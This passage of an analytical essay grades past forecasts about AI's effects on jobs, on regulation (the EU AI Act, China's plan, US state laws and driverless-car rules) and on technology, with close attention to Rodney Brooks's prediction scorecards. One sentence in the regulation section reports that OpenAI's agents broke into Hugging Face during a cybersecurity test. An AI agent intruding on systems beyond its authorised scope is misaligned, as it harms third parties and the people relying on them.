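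The Danish and American findings are less contradictory than they look. Employers who need fewer people usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so AI's effect would appear first among people looking for their first job. They are a small part of the workforce, so a fall in their employment would barely change a national average.

Companies report little change so far but expect more. *Firm Data on AI* (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their company over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. Those effects are small compared with the forecasts of 2016–2018, and the World Economic Forum's surveys suggest that employers may overestimate how fast they will automate. But the executives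 answered before most of the AI advances of 2026, so they could be underestimating the effects this time.

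## Did regulation take the form and pace that was expected?

In 2016, experts correctly expected that the United States would not pass a general AI law soon. Many also thought governments could leave AI to each industry's existing regulators, a view that has held up less well. The European Union and China have written rules specifically for AI, US states have passed their own laws, and courts are hearing cases that few people predicted. The House of Representatives passed a driverless-car bill in 2017, but nine years later Congress has still not enacted one.

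### Predictions and lobbying positions

Much of what people said about AI regulation in those years was advice, such as the claim that a law "would be misguided." We can judge whether such advice was wise, but later events can't prove or disprove it as they could a prediction.

In *Prospects and Recommendations for Public Policy*, a chapter of the Stanford panel's report, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) recommended new or reworked laws but not "stricter" ones. The panel also advised against regulating AI as a whole, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ between fields. In another chapter, AI100's *Guidelines for the Future*, the panel predicted that pressure for tougher regulation was "inevitable". Stone and colleagues thought the US was unlikely to treat AI comprehensively "in the near term", because at least sixteen agencies shared the work. They also thought product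 liability would probably grow as machines acted with less human control.

In a White House report of the same year, the National Science and Technology Council summarised the view of people who had answered a public request for comments that broad regulation of AI would be "inadvisable at this time". People often mistake this for the council's own view. The American Action Forum, a think tank that had sent in comments, credited the administration with agreeing with it. The council's own advice was to ask whether existing rules already covered a risk and to adapt them if they didn't.

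Elon Musk took the opposite side. Morris (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* that Musk told US state governors it would be "too late" if they waited to react to AI. He argued that no company would pause by itself, because its shareholders would ask why a competitor was moving faster. According to the Future of Life Institute, some AI researchers worried that regulation would be unhelpful or stifle innovation. Musk's warning is too vague to test, but his own actions support his argument about competition. In March 2023 he signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and that July he announced his own AI company, xAI.

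Microsoft's *The Future Computed* (January 2018) compared AI law with privacy law in 1998, when hardly any lawyers specialised in privacy, and predicted that lawyers would be practising AI law by 2038. They already are. If the field began with the EU's AI Act of 2024, it took six years instead of the forecast 20, a delay ratio of 0.3. Microsoft's calls in 2018 for a law on facial recognition were lobbying, although they included a warning that the technology could do serious social harm within five years if governments did nothing.

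*Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*, published by Google in January 2019, argued that existing law and self-regulation had mostly worked and would continue to be enough in the great majority of cases. But it asked governments for more guidance in five areas, including safety and liability.

Think tanks worried about the GDPR, the European data protection law that took effect in May 2018. Nick Wallace and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation forecast that it would slow AI in Europe and put European companies at a disadvantage. The law did interrupt or delay some products. Italy's data regulator forced ChatGPT offline for about four weeks in 2023, and Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe until March 2025. Europe also produces far fewer leading models than the US or China. But Europe already had less venture capital and fewer large technology companies before 2018, so nobody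 can say how much of the gap is due to the GDPR. China adopted a privacy law partly modelled on the GDPR in 2021, and its laboratories still became the strongest competitors to the American ones.

### China's plan

China's State Council published a development plan in July 2017 that set deadlines for rules as well as technology. These deadlines were targets set by a government that had the power to write the rules itself.

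China aimed to have initial ethical norms, policies and regulations "in some areas" by 2020, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). It met that target. A government committee issued principles for responsible AI in 2019, and from January 2020 online services had to label faked video and audio.

The target for 2025 was an initial set of AI laws and regulations, along with the ability to assess AI systems for security. China largely met this target too. It regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022, faked media in January 2023 and generative AI that August. Companies offering chatbots to the public generally have to pass a security assessment and register first, and hundreds have done so. China arguably fell short on laws, since most of these are agency rules and it still has no separate AI law, though the legislature added a provision on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October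 2025.

The plan also set a target size for the "core" AI industry of more than 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 400 billion by 2025. Estimates for 2020 ranged from about 150 billion to 300 billion, and official figures for 2024 were already above 700 billion. China therefore appears to have met both targets, though this depends on which companies count as core. The technology targets are harder to judge because there is no test for phrases such as "in step with globally advanced levels".

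DigiChina gives China's aim for 2030 as "more comprehensive" laws. The State Council put an AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023 and 2024 but left it off in 2025. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's "China fits AI with a 'safety valve'".

### A law for general-purpose models

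Relying on existing regulators made sense if each AI system did one job. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could check software that reads scans, and financial regulators could watch trading programs. The Stanford panel reasoned this way because it knew of no general-purpose AI. The approach has worked reasonably well for single-purpose medical tools, such as radiology software, which the FDA authorises under its ordinary rules for devices.

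Language models don't fit this arrangement. The same model can answer a medical question, draft a contract and write a program, so no single industry regulator is responsible for it. Its developer may not know which of these a customer will want.

European officials made a similar mistake. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted AI by use, with strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states added rules for these models after ChatGPT appeared during their negotiations. Under the final Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must test it for dangers and report serious incidents. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about a thirtieth of that amount, and training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 50 times that amount.

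The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans, including one on scoring people by their social behaviour, have applied since February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. Under that plan, they would start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

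Voluntary principles have proved easy to change. In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, and in February 2025 it dropped the promise. A company can have good reasons to revise its principles, but a government that relied on Google's would have had no say in the change.

### State governments and courts

The forecasts about American regulation mostly concerned Congress and federal agencies, but the states acted first. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures adopted by 38 states in 2025. Most were narrow, but California's law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for avoiding catastrophic harm and to report serious safety incidents. New York passed a similar law that December.

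Courts have become another route to regulation, as Stone and colleagues partly foresaw. Families have brought product liability claims against chatbot companies over suicides, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to extend their product liability laws to software. The panel also listed areas of law that AI would affect, from privacy to taxation. The list, which it said was incomplete, omitted copyright in training data, which has produced some of the most expensive disputes. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books.

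Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI" (October 2026). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

California brought a different kind of case in November, suing OpenAI after the company's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The state calls the attack a foreseeable result of poor safeguards ("California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards," Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The panel had identified foreseeability as a problem ten years earlier, because courts usually award compensation only for harm that a defendant could have foreseen, and an AI system may do things its designers didn't expect. It is too early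 to know whether courts will hold developers responsible in these cases.

### Changes of direction

Few forecasters in 2016–2019 allowed for governments reversing their own policies. President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results in October 2023, and President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against blocking state AI laws for ten years. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

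Federal policy was still inconsistent in late 2026. In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" (Reuters, "Trump says AI risks can be managed...", November 2026). About two weeks later, he told foreign leaders that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, "Trump warns against robust regulations...", November 2026).

A forecast about regulation should specify whether it means passing a law or enforcing one. Colorado passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024, then postponed it in 2025 before it took effect. Someone who predicted that a state would pass such a law by 2025 would have been right, but not if they also predicted that companies would be complying with it by then.

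| Source | Forecast or target | Made | Due | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford panel | Pressure for tougher regulation | 2016 | No date | New laws in the EU, China and US states | Right |
| Stanford panel | No comprehensive US treatment "in the near term" | 2016 | No date | Still no general federal law | Right |
| Stanford panel | Product liability will probably grow | 2016 | No date | Lawsuits over chatbots; wider EU liability | Right |
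| Musk | Rules that react to AI will come too late | 2017 | No date | No test of "too late" | Not gradable |
| China | Norms and regulations "in some areas" | 2017 | 2020 | Principles in 2019, rules on fakes in 2020 | Target met |
| China | Initial laws and security assessment | 2017 | 2025 | Several sets of rules, but no separate AI law | Target largely met |
| Microsoft | Lawyers will practise AI law | 2018 | 2038 | They already do | Right |
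| Wallace and Castro | The GDPR will put European AI companies at a disadvantage | 2018 | No date | Some delays; overall effect unknown | Not gradable |
| Google | Existing law and self-regulation will usually be enough | 2019 | No date | No test of "enough" | Not gradable |

The forecast about the "near term" was correct whether the phrase meant two years or ten, but it was also fairly safe, since Congress passes few major laws on any subject. Google's forecast was wrong if "enough" meant that existing law would satisfy governments, because it did not satisfy the EU or China. If "enough" meant that existing law would prevent most serious harm, nobody has the data to judge the forecast.

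### Driverless cars

Driverless cars should have been an easy case for existing regulators because they are a single product and the US already had a federal agency for car safety, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). People who commented for the National Science and Technology Council in 2016 expected vehicle rules to adapt within their existing structure.

American law makes driverless cars difficult to regulate because it divides responsibility for road safety. The federal government sets vehicle standards, while states license drivers and write traffic laws. A driverless car is both vehicle and driver, so both levels of government can claim authority over it.

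Federal standards were also written for cars with human drivers. They required equipment such as a brake pedal, and a company could leave it out only with an exemption, which covered at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Ford's promised car without pedals or a steering wheel would have needed an exemption, and 2,500 a year is too few for mass production, so Ford's 2016 forecast depended on a change in the law as well as on engineering.

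The House tried to make that change with the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised the limit in stages to 100,000. The House passed the bill by voice vote in September 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment*. A voice vote usually means little opposition, so an observer could reasonably have expected a law within a year or so.

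The Senate's version, the AV START Act, left committee but then stalled. Its sponsors had wanted the Senate to pass it in late 2017. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* describes disputes over how far federal law should override state and local rules, and over trucking jobs. Neither the House nor the Senate bill became law, according to Canis (2021), *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment*.

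Congress was having much the same argument in 2026. A new SELF DRIVE Act would set safety standards, override state laws and allow cars without manual controls. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that an industry group representing Waymo supported the bill and unions resisted it. In February the bill passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, one of its two sponsors, withdrew her support and voted against it, though she still expected the parties to agree eventually.

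Driverless trucks did better, partly because a different House committee handles them. In May, that committee voted 62 to 2 to approve a national framework for them as part of a larger transport bill, according to *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (Office of Congressman Vince Fong, 2026). Transport legislation was still in dispute that November, when campaigners were petitioning Democrats to abandon a new bill (Wilson, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, 2026).

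NHTSA has been adapting its rules one at a time, much as the commenters of 2016 suggested, but very slowly. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a law firm's review, lists proposals to exempt cars without manual controls from rules on windscreen wipers, defrosters and gear displays. NHTSA didn't propose dropping the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brake controls in cars that no human will ever drive until June 2026. Existing rules cover a car's equipment much better than its driving. For example, these cars would still have to stop within the same distance, but, as NHTSA acknowledged, such a standard doesn't test whether a car brakes at the right moment.

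That month NHTSA also withdrew a plan for a voluntary federal programme. Companies had indicated that few would join, and safety groups had said a voluntary scheme would not be comprehensive enough. Since neither side wanted the programme, this is some of the clearer evidence against relying on voluntary measures. By July the government was working on requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

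Also in July, Amazon's driverless-car company Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, as reported in Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). Zoox's cars have no manual controls, and the company could not charge for rides until then.

States and cities have made most of the decisions in the meantime. Texas, which once had very light rules, introduced new safety requirements in 2026, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (Bash, 2026) reports that on 12 November a council committee in Washington, D.C., rejected a bill to allow driverless taxis. Companies can therefore run driverless taxis in Houston but not in Washington.

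The lack of a federal law probably did little to delay Waymo, which uses cars with steering wheels and needed only state permission. It did more harm to companies that designed vehicles without steering wheels. In 2024 General Motors gave up on the Origin, a purpose-built vehicle for Cruise, and blamed regulatory uncertainty as well as cost. Even so, an earlier law would not have made the forecasts for 2019 to 2021 come true, because no company was ready to run a large driverless fleet in 2018.

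Local politics could slow the next stage more. The Stanford panel expected driverless car accidents to attract more attention than ordinary ones, and minor incidents have also drawn extra attention. After Waymo cars held up emergency crews, a California congressman proposed national procedures for robotaxis at fires and crashes, as Maxwell (2026) describes in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*.

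### Predictions that may have changed the outcome

A forecast about regulation can affect what legislators do, and Microsoft's campaign for a facial-recognition law is a good example. Its home state, Washington, passed one in March 2020 with the company's support, and the senator who sponsored it also worked for Microsoft. The law requires public agencies to report on their use of the technology and generally to get a warrant for continuous surveillance. Washington might have passed a law without the campaign, perhaps a stricter one, since San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019. Congress has still not passed a general law on the subject.

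Warnings can also prevent the thing they predict. If governments had followed Musk's advice and avoided a disaster, his warning might now look exaggerated. The same could happen to Wallace and Castro's forecast about the GDPR. In November 2025, after years of complaints that regulation was holding European companies back, the European Commission proposed relaxing parts of the law to make it easier to train AI on personal data. If the change helps those companies catch up, the forecast will look less accurate, even though arguments like Wallace and Castro's helped bring about the change.

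## Did the sceptics forecast better?

Sceptics forecast driverless cars and robots much better than the companies building them did, but they misjudged language models. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, has the fullest forecasting record. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, to counter what he saw as hype, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050.

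Brooks used three kinds of date. "NET 2023" means no earlier than 2023, and he told a reader that he was "100% sure" such events would not happen sooner. "BY 2020" means the event will have happened by 2020. "NIML", or "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050, when Brooks would be 95. A few predictions give a window, with both a NET and a BY date.

The table covers the predictions about driverless cars, AI and robots whose outcomes are now known. It leaves out predictions about electric and flying cars, and one prediction that Brooks said was already true when he wrote it. Brooks's own grades come from his yearly reviews up to Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*.

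| Prediction | Date | What happened | Brooks's grade | Independent grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway lane for driverless cars only | NET 2021 | None in the US | Right, but too optimistic | Right |
| Such a lane with faster, closely spaced cars | NET 2024 | None in the US | Right | Right |
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in a major US city | NET 2022 | Cruise opened in San Francisco in 2022 | Right | Right |
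| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | NET 2025 | Waymo passed 10 in 2026 | Right | Right |
| Driverless delivery vehicles in part of a major US city | NET 2023 | Pizza deliveries in Houston from 2021 | Right | Not gradable |
| Profitable, human-free garage where cars park themselves | NET 2023 | A German garage won approval in late 2022, but people still used it | Right | Right |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up point | NET 2032 | Waymo opened to all in San Francisco in 2024 | "Hemming and hawing" | Wrong |
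| Technical press reports limits of deep learning | BY 2018 | It did | Right | Right |
| Popular press has stories that the deep learning era is over | BY 2020 | At least one magazine said so | Right | Right, on a lenient reading |
| Investors want more than "X + Deep Learning" | NET 2021 | No way to tell | Too pessimistic | Not gradable |
| Press and researchers outgrow the Turing test | NET 2022 | No clear test | Right | Not gradable |
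| "Next big thing" beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Language models, which are deep learning | Right | Partly right |
| Laboratory robot carries a parcel from a vehicle into a house | NET 2025 | No convincing demonstration | Right | Right |
| Laboratory robot gets around almost any US home | NET 2026 | No convincing demonstration | Right | Right |
| Conversational agent with long-term context in use | 2025 | Assistants had memory by then | Too optimistic | Right |

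Ten of the twelve gradable predictions were right, one was partly right and one was wrong. The independent grades differ from Brooks's own in six rows, sometimes in his favour. The grade for the Houston prediction depends on whether a pizza counts as a package. Domino's began using Nuro's driverless pods in one Houston neighbourhood in April 2021, but Brooks wrote in January 2022 that nothing like this was happening on city streets.

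Car executives did far worse. Brooks kept a list of their forecasts, which he had copied from a website in March 2017. By January 2026, the dates of 18 of the 20 forecasts had passed, and he judged that none had come true, even late. The number of forecasts he counts varies between his reviews, and his definition of driverless is strict, but the forecasts would still have missed their dates under a looser one.

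### Why "no earlier than" predictions are easier

"No earlier than 2023" and "by 2022" are exact opposites, so one of them must be right. But most new products don't appear in any particular span of a few years. If an event has the same chance h of happening each year, the chance that it will not happen for n years is

$$P(\text{not yet}) = (1-h)^n$$

If h, the chance each year that the predicted event happens, is 5%, a "no earlier than 2023" (NET) prediction made at the start of 2018 has a 77% chance of being right (0.95⁵), and a "by 2022" prediction has a 23% chance. Someone who knew only that rate and made eight such NET predictions would expect to get about six right. Brooks made eight gradable predictions with only a NET date and got seven right.

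A NET prediction also can't be wrong because the event happens late. Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so the prediction is safe, although he now thinks the date was probably "wildly optimistic". Among his space predictions, which used the same notation, every NET date that has come due held, but only two of the four BY dates did. Brooks told a reader in 2018 that his one worry was that he had used too many BYs.

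Some of Brooks's NET predictions still deserve credit because they contradicted the industry and were close to the actual timing. General Motors expected a large driverless taxi service in 2019, whereas Brooks said that even a restricted one would not come before 2022, the year Cruise's service opened. Waymo reached ten cities one year after the earliest date Brooks had given for that.

Brooks (2022) deserves less credit for his predictions about special freeway lanes and self-parking garages. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, he wrote that nobody was working on either idea and asked whether he deserved credit for saying they wouldn't happen soon. He was wrong that nobody was working on the garages, since Bosch and Mercedes won approval that year for cars to park themselves at Stuttgart airport.

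The date in the first taxi prediction also changed without explanation. It is 2022 in the original post and the reviews up to Brooks (2021), *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, but 2021 in later ones. This doesn't affect the grade, because the only serious possible counterexample, Waymo's service in Chandler, Arizona, opened to the public without drivers in October 2020, before either date. Brooks (2020) had already argued that Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, is not what most Americans would call a major city, which seems fair.

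### Redefining the driverless taxi

Brooks expected driverless taxis to begin with marked stops, like buses. He gave 2032 as the earliest date for a service with "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, eight years before that date. Brooks (2025) conceded that it "looks and feels like" what he had described, but instead of marking the prediction wrong, he put it in a new category, "hemming and hawing", for things that appear to have arrived but aren't what companies had promised.

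His reason is that the companies promised cars that would drive themselves, while Waymo's cars request advice from remote staff. This matters to him because a driverless taxi was supposed to save the cost of a driver, and paying remote staff reduces that saving. He raised the objection before Waymo succeeded. In January 2019 he added a note that ruled out a human "operating it remotely", and two years later he urged reporters to ask whether remote staff could direct a stuck car.

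Even so, the objection doesn't make the prediction correct. The 2018 wording doesn't mention remote helpers, and giving a car advice is not driving it. Brooks cited reports of human input every one to two miles, but Waymo's cars in California now stop for help far less often, so remote help probably costs much less than he assumed.

Brooks has also applied the test inconsistently. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (2023), he called Cruise's taxis "truly driverless" after riding in them, then changed his mind when Cruise disclosed how often its staff intervened. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026), he agreed to count services like Waymo's when grading another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. If Waymo counts there, it should also count for the 2032 prediction.

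Brooks could also argue that Waymo's cars choose where to stop. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he describes one that left him somewhere other than his house after 20 minutes on the line with customer support. But stopping near the address a rider chose is much closer to letting the rider choose freely than to using marked bus stops.

The stronger defence is that Waymo still appears to lose money. Brooks wrote in the 2018 post that his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses" rather than demonstrations, so a grader who took this literally would leave the prediction open. However, "wrong" is the fairer grade, because only the garage prediction specifically requires a profit, and Brooks compared the taxi service with Uber and Lyft, which were losing money themselves in 2018.

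A stricter definition of the event helps a "no earlier than" (NET) prediction more than any other kind. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date, so a forecaster who keeps tightening the definition can stay right indefinitely.

In July 2026, Brooks closed seven predictions before their deadlines, including five about cars and robots. All five look safe, but his reasoning about the 50 cities soon went out of date. He expected Waymo to grow from five cities to ten in 2026, so it would then have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. Waymo had reached 15 by the end of October, so it would need to grow only a little more than threefold. That is still very unlikely, but he would have lost nothing by waiting until the deadline.

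### Long conversations

Brooks's habit of raising the standard also led him to mark down a prediction that would otherwise have counted as a success. He predicted that a conversational agent that "carries long term context" and avoids repetitive patterns would be in use in 2025. In January 2026 he graded this as too optimistic, because language models have no memory beyond the text they are given and would need a separate mechanism for lasting storage.

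In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations, and Amazon's Alexa+ could remember facts and preferences. These systems store information outside the model and supply it with the relevant parts when needed. Brooks wanted an agent that talks as if it understands "the flow of human worlds", but his 2018 prediction didn't include that requirement. A strict grader could object that chatbots have recognisable habits of speech, though they are far less repetitive than the assistants of 2018.

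### Did anything replace deep learning?

Brooks predicted that a widely accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and said researchers had already published papers on it. He counts language models as fulfilling the prediction, and a columnist agreed in the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). ChatGPT came out a month before the window opened, so the timing was good, though Brooks admits it was lucky. Google's transformer paper was already out when he made the prediction, as it required.

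In January 2022 Brooks wrote that all the candidates for the next big thing so far were derived from deep learning, and that if nothing else came along he would probably have to give himself "a bad grade". Language models then became the next big thing, and he graded his prediction as correct, although they are also a form of deep learning.

Brooks's best defence is a 2018 exchange with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. LeCun objected that the general method wasn't going away. Brooks replied that he meant only that the hype would burst and that AI would get a new "poster child". Language models fit the latter description, so "partly right" seems a reasonable grade.

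Brooks underestimated language models. In January 2021 he endorsed a comparison of GPT-3 to a ouija board and wrote that its random rants would keep it out of "any serious product". Six months later GitHub previewed Copilot, a programming assistant built on a descendant of GPT-3. In January 2022 he still thought language models were not nearly as important as people imagined.

Brooks was right that popular outlets would be calling the deep learning era over by 2020, if *MIT Technology Review* counts as one. He cited an *Economist* headline about AI's limitations, which is a weaker claim. Better evidence is a January 2019 story in *MIT Technology Review*, for which the reporter Karen Hao analysed the abstracts of 16,625 AI papers and concluded that the era was coming to an end. She argued that a different technique had dominated in each decade, so the 2020s would probably bring another change.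 Her forecast was wrong, because larger neural networks have dominated the 2020s so far.

### The AI winter that did not come

Other sceptics expected an "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest like those of the 1970s and late 1980s. In May 2018 the AI researcher Filip Piekniewski wrote that one was "well on its way". He argued that much larger neural networks weren't proportionally more capable and that self-driving cars were struggling. He said that an AI winter, like a stock market crash, was almost certain to come but impossible to date.

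Piekniewski's forecast had no date, so it can't yet be proved wrong, but anyone who acted on it would have missed the largest boom in AI's history. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company together spent well over $300 billion on data centres and other equipment, much of it for AI. Piekniewski was right that driverless cars would take longer than promised, but wrong to treat them as a guide to the whole field. In his January 2020 review, Brooks also worried about what would happen when the deep learning "bubble" burst, but he didn't give a date either.

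A narrower sceptical forecast did much better. In April 2019, after Musk forecast a million Tesla robotaxis, Brooks and Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat every one on the road at the end of 2020. No Tesla robotaxis were on the road by then. Lee wasn't sceptical about all AI forecasts, since he also expected robots to replace half of all jobs.

### Where doubt worked and where it failed

Brooks judged how soon a technology would arrive by how much of it already existed. He thought it was a long way off if nobody had demonstrated it in a laboratory, and still distant if there were only prototypes. It might come fairly soon if people were already using versions of it widely and the remaining work was mostly improving them, though customers might still not want it.

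This worked well for machines that companies have to manufacture, insure and repair. Brooks also expected unforeseen problems, and he didn't accept Covid as an excuse for other forecasters' missed dates, because underestimating the unexpected was the mistake he was warning about. If anything, he was too hopeful about robots, since he had expected more progress by now on machines that can help elderly people out of bed.

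The method worked badly for language models, which people could use on phones and computers they already owned. In August 2026 Brooks wrote that software typically takes 20 years or more to scale up, yet ChatGPT attracted hundreds of millions of users within three years. His rule may still hold for the slower job of reorganising businesses around AI.

In January 2026, Brooks answered "No and yes" when asked, in effect, whether he had foreseen language models. The surprise he discussed at greatest length was SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later. He also recalled nearly predicting that Bitcoin, then above $12,000, would fall to $200, which would have been badly wrong. He left that prediction out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies.

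He was most wrong about how general AI would become. In 2018 he expected separate "point solutions for a long, long time to come", much as the Stanford panel had. Two years later he compared what AI had gained from the enormous growth in computing power since 2012 with what one person learns in the same period, and was unimpressed. The comparison fairly measured how far the machines of 2020 still had to go, but it didn't account for how fast they were improving.

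## Which errors recur, and what explains them?

In the late 2010s, companies and analysts often predicted that AI products would spread sooner than they did, while researchers often predicted that machines would master language and mathematics later than they did. No single cause explains both errors.

### The combined record

The table combines the grades by subject. "Too early" means the forecast date came before the event, and "too late" means it came after. Researchers in the 2016 survey gave dates by which a task had even odds of being feasible, so their rows show how many tasks machines had done by December 2026.

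| Subject | Forecasters | Forecasts | Came true, of those gradable | Usual error | Typical delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Carmakers and ride companies | 8 | 0 of 7 | Too early | At least 3.3 |
| Cars | Brooks | 7 | 5 of 6 | One too late | 0.5 for that one |
| Assistants | Technology companies | 6 | 3 of 4 | Wrong product | No dates |
| Assistants | Analysts and consultants | 5 | 0 of 2 | Too early | At least 2.5 for one |
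| Language, code, sound and images | Researchers | 18 | 10 of 11 | Too late | Below 1 |
| Language | McKinsey | 1 | 0 of 1 | Too late | 0.6 or less |
| Mathematics and physics | Researchers | 3 | 2 of 2 | Far too late | 0.2–0.3 |
| Games | Researchers | 8 | 3 of 8 | Too early | At least 1.1 |
| Robotics | Researchers | 3 | 1 of 3 | Too early | At least 1 |
| Robotics and assistants | Brooks | 3 | 3 of 3 | None | No misses |
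| Jobs | Analysts, consultancies and employers | 9 | 0 of 3 | Too early | At least 1.8 |
| Jobs | Hinton and Lee | 3 | 0 of 2 | Too early | At least 2 |
| Regulation | Academics and think tanks | 4 | 3 of 3 | None | No dates |
| Regulation | Companies, executives and analysts | 4 | 1 of 2 | Both ways | 0.3 and at least 1.8 |

The table omits forecasts on other subjects, such as company takeovers, and China's deadlines, which were targets.

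Only 57 of these 82 forecasts can be graded. One survey supplied 24 of the 57, and Brooks supplied another nine. The carmakers' row is the least representative because it contains only well-known promises. Less famous ones sometimes did better. In 2017 Honda expected to have a car on the market by 2020 that could drive itself in some conditions, with a driver ready to take over. The car arrived three months late, according to Gizmodo's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?*, though Honda leased out only 100 of them.

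Even a random sample this small would leave the true success rate very uncertain. If carmakers' forecasts came true 35% of the time, seven independent forecasts would still all be wrong about once in 20 tries. Three independent job forecasts would all be wrong about as often even with a success rate of 63%.

The car forecasts weren't independent either. According to the Los Angeles Times, carmakers, software developers and ride companies were all predicting through 2017 that self-driving cars would arrive by 2022. If they were copying one another, the seven failures are weaker evidence than seven independent failures would be.

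### Which patterns hold up

The best-supported pattern is that forecasters expected wide use too soon. Companies, analysts, consultancies and employers made 12 gradable forecasts about cars, voice products and jobs, and none fully came true. The pattern is weaker for software that people can use on devices they already own. ChatGPT spread very quickly, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters underestimated how fast AI revenue would grow in 2025.

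Forecasts of when software would gain new abilities tended to be too late, most of all in mathematics, and not only among researchers. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters in 2021 predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model scored about 50% that month.

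There are exceptions, especially over short periods. Brundage gave 60% odds that speech recognition would be essentially solved, then graded the forecast as false. The scenario "AI 2027" predicted a score of 85% on a programming test by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

The evidence that people expect machines to do physical tasks too early is limited. The survey included only three such tasks, and a robot did one of them by the predicted date. Driverless cars add little support, because one had already carried a lone passenger in 2015. Carmakers mainly misjudged how soon they could turn that ability into a service.

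Many forecasters also wrongly assumed that AI products would keep the form they had at the time. Microsoft expected useful conversations with computers to happen in Skype, and Gartner expected people to browse without screens. In a 1963 passage Muehlhauser quotes, the mathematician Claude Shannon warned that people predict faster trains and overlook the aeroplane.

In *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I*, Brooks (2023) similarly complains that the industry assumed driverless cars would replace human drivers one for one on unchanged roads, although earlier changes in transport had brought new infrastructure such as canals, railways and motorways. He thinks driverless cars would have arrived sooner if roads had been equipped to help them. He may be right, but Waymo's service runs on ordinary streets, so the industry's assumption has proved more accurate than its predicted dates.

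Grading forecasts cannot show what forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti call omissions as serious as false predictions, but they did not measure them in their study. The 2016 outlook reports left out general-purpose programs that write text and code, which is probably a bigger error than any date they got wrong. To measure omissions fairly, a reviewer would need an independent list of important developments, such as the best-selling AI products, because anyone choosing examples with hindsight can always find something a report missed.

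Finally, some forecasts were more precise than their evidence allowed. Gartner's jobs forecast implied a net gain that would vanish if job losses were 28% higher than predicted. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* describes how forecasters commonly produce a date for advanced AI. They choose an indicator, estimate its growth and calculate when it will cross a threshold. This gives an exact date even if the indicator has only a few reliable measurements. McKinsey avoided this error by giving a 40-year range.

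### The planning fallacy

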